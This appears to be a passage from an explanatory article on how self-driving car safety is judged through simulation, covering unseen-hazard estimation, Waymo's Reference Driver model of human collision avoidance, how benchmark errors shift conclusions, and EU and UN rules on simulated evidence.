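The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers can search for unknown hazards through analysis, varied simulations, long drives on real roads and monitoring after release. Once they find one, it becomes a known hazard that they can test directly. The standard does not require them to find every hazard, but they have to argue that the remaining ones are rare enough.

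In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a formula, which he credited to Alan Turing, that illustrates why the source of the data matters. It estimates the share of future events that will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events seen. If a fleet has recorded 500 near misses, and 20 kinds of near miss have occurred only once, about 4% (20/500) of the next near misses should be of a kind the fleet has not recorded.

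When applied to simulated near misses, the same calculation estimates what the simulator has yet to produce. If the simulated pedestrians cannot turn back, the estimate could fall almost to zero even though the simulation has never included a near miss with a pedestrian who turns back.

### Comparing a driving system with a model of a human

Judging safety also requires a benchmark. The EU regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Developers can compare fleet crash rates with those of human drivers after the cars have driven many miles. To compare an automated car with a human driver in one simulated emergency, they need a model of how that driver would respond.

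Early benchmarks were simple, such as the driver in UN Regulation No. 157, who starts braking a fixed 0.75 seconds after perceiving a risk. In Waymo's earlier model, NIEON ("Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict"), the response time depends on how the situation develops and is measured from when events stop matching what the driver expected.

In June 2026, Waymo introduced a successor called the Reference Driver, or ReD, which also chooses how to brake and steer (Waymo, 2026). Waymo developed it with Delft University of Technology and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. The underlying research appears in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo.

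The model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats behaviour as an attempt to minimise surprise. Every 0.2 seconds, the simulated driver estimates what the other vehicle is doing and predicts 75 possible futures for it over the next six seconds. It scores its own plan in those futures. A plan loses points for collisions, leaving the lane, driving slower or faster than desired, and harsh braking or steering. Surprise is the difference between the best possible score and the expected score of the current plan:

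surprise = best possible score − expected score of the current plan

evidence = previous evidence + λ × surprise

Here λ is a fixed number that sets how quickly surprise builds up. When the evidence reaches 1, the driver abandons its plan and searches for a better one. If each step adds 0.35, this takes three steps, or 0.6 seconds. If each step adds 0.1, it takes ten steps, or 2 seconds. The driver therefore responds sooner when the danger is greater.

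Schumann and colleagues illustrate this with two cars travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart. The car in front brakes. The simulated driver behind takes 0.6 seconds to notice, because it judges movement by how quickly the car ahead grows in its field of view and cannot detect very slow growth. Its surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold. Moving its foot from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.2 seconds more, so its car starts to slow 1.4 seconds after the one in front.

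The simulated driver also assumes that others will follow the rules until they visibly break them, which can delay its response. Without this assumption, it avoided nearly every collision in a junction test where real participants often crashed. Removing the gradual build-up of surprise also made it respond faster than people do.

### How well the Reference Driver matches people

Schumann and colleagues adjusted 13 of the model's settings by hand to reproduce human behaviour in two types of emergency. They then tested it, without further changes, in a third:

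| Emergency | Human data | Used to adjust the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | Published response times and records of real braking | Yes | Response times and braking strength followed the human patterns |
| An oncoming car enters the lane | 21 or 22 responses per variant, in a British driving simulator | Yes | Similar escape directions and collision patterns, but steering at least half a second late in one variant |
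| A car turns into the lane without yielding | 26 responses per variant, in a Canadian driving simulator | No | Typical response times generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones |

The third result is the strongest because the researchers had not fitted the model to it. The test was still small and involved one other vehicle, and the participants knew that a crash in a driving simulator could not hurt them. The model's response times also varied less than real people's, probably because every run used the same settings.

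Waymo calls ReD a benchmark for a "careful, competent" driver, but the researchers aimed to reproduce what participants did, including their crashes. In the hardest version of the oncoming-car test, most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 51.6%. The lower rate may be less typical of people, but it is arguably closer to what a very skilled driver would achieve.

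The model leaves out distraction, which makes it a stricter standard than the average driver. It also leaves out glare, rain, darkness and the limits on people's ability to detect sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. It assumes that the other vehicle will not react to the modelled driver's actions, and the researchers tested it only in conflicts with one other vehicle. They acknowledge these limitations and warn that the model's assumptions may not suit countries with other driving customs. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can test some of these points.

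### How an error in the benchmark changes the result

Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² is travelling at 15 m/s when an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead. Once the brakes come on, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. A driver who responds in 1.0 second covers 15 metres before braking and stops with about a metre to spare. A driver who responds in 1.2 seconds covers 18 metres before braking, which leaves 12 metres, and hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 8 × 12), or about 5.7 m/s.

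If a self-driving car hits the same obstacle at 3 m/s, it does better than the driver who reacts more slowly and worse than the one who reacts faster. An error of 0.2 seconds in the benchmark's reaction time is enough to reverse the conclusion, although most emergencies are not this close.

The effect on an overall claim can be just as large. In 1,000 simulated emergencies, a self-driving car might crash 100 times and the benchmark driver 200 times, so the car would appear to have 50% fewer crashes. If a real careful driver would have crashed only 120 times, the reduction would be about 17%. If the real driver would have crashed 90 times, the car would be worse.

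Testing a self-driving car and a model of a human driver in the same simulator doesn't necessarily cancel the simulator's errors. If simulated pedestrians never turn back, the simulator will overstate the safety of a self-driving car that passes close behind them, but not of a human model that waits for them.

A comparison that starts once the danger has appeared would miss that a careful driver might have slowed down earlier, as the Santa Monica collision illustrates. Waymo says ReD can model this anticipation, but Schumann and colleagues tested how it responds after another vehicle has created the danger.

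### Can simulation stand as proof?

The practical argument for simulation is strong, since testing rare dangers on public roads would take too long and put people at risk. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* describes simulation as an "essential pillar" of the UN approach. rFpro sells simulation software, so it has an interest in that view, but it is right that no other method can cover as many rare emergencies.

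A developer may choose the scenarios, build the traffic model, set the threshold for agreement and write the handbook, so an outsider who sees only the results cannot tell whether the most difficult cases were tested. In the paired tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, full simulation missed every failure of the real car. Similar results from a company's simulator would look reassuring until somebody compared them with road tests. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the new UN rules a beginning rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology.

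Some proposals for applying the UN rules would give assessors more control. *ADS* (2026), from the engineering standards body SAE, would let an assessor request further scenarios and evidence, and use separate tests to check whether the manufacturer's results are accurate. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) would allow these tests to be virtual, within the limits of the simulator. If the assessor runs them in the manufacturer's own simulator, they can expose selective or incorrect reporting, but not a mistaken assumption in the simulator about how people behave.

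The two positions are easier to reconcile for some claims than for others. A track test can confirm that a car stops for a stationary obstacle at several speeds, and a validated simulator can reasonably fill in the speeds between them. Whether a car merges safely depends on how other drivers respond, and a track test with scripted drivers cannot establish that. The objection is stronger for claims like this, and simulated results need supporting evidence from real traffic.

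EU law provides one way to check simulated results against real driving. Manufacturers must report every year whether their cars' performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before approval. If a simulator is badly wrong about how often drivers yield, the error would soon show up in real merges, but often as hard braking rather than a crash. The regulation's definitions include emergency manoeuvres to prevent a collision, but these are not on its list of events to report, so a manufacturer could comply without publishing the numbers that would show its simulator was wrong.
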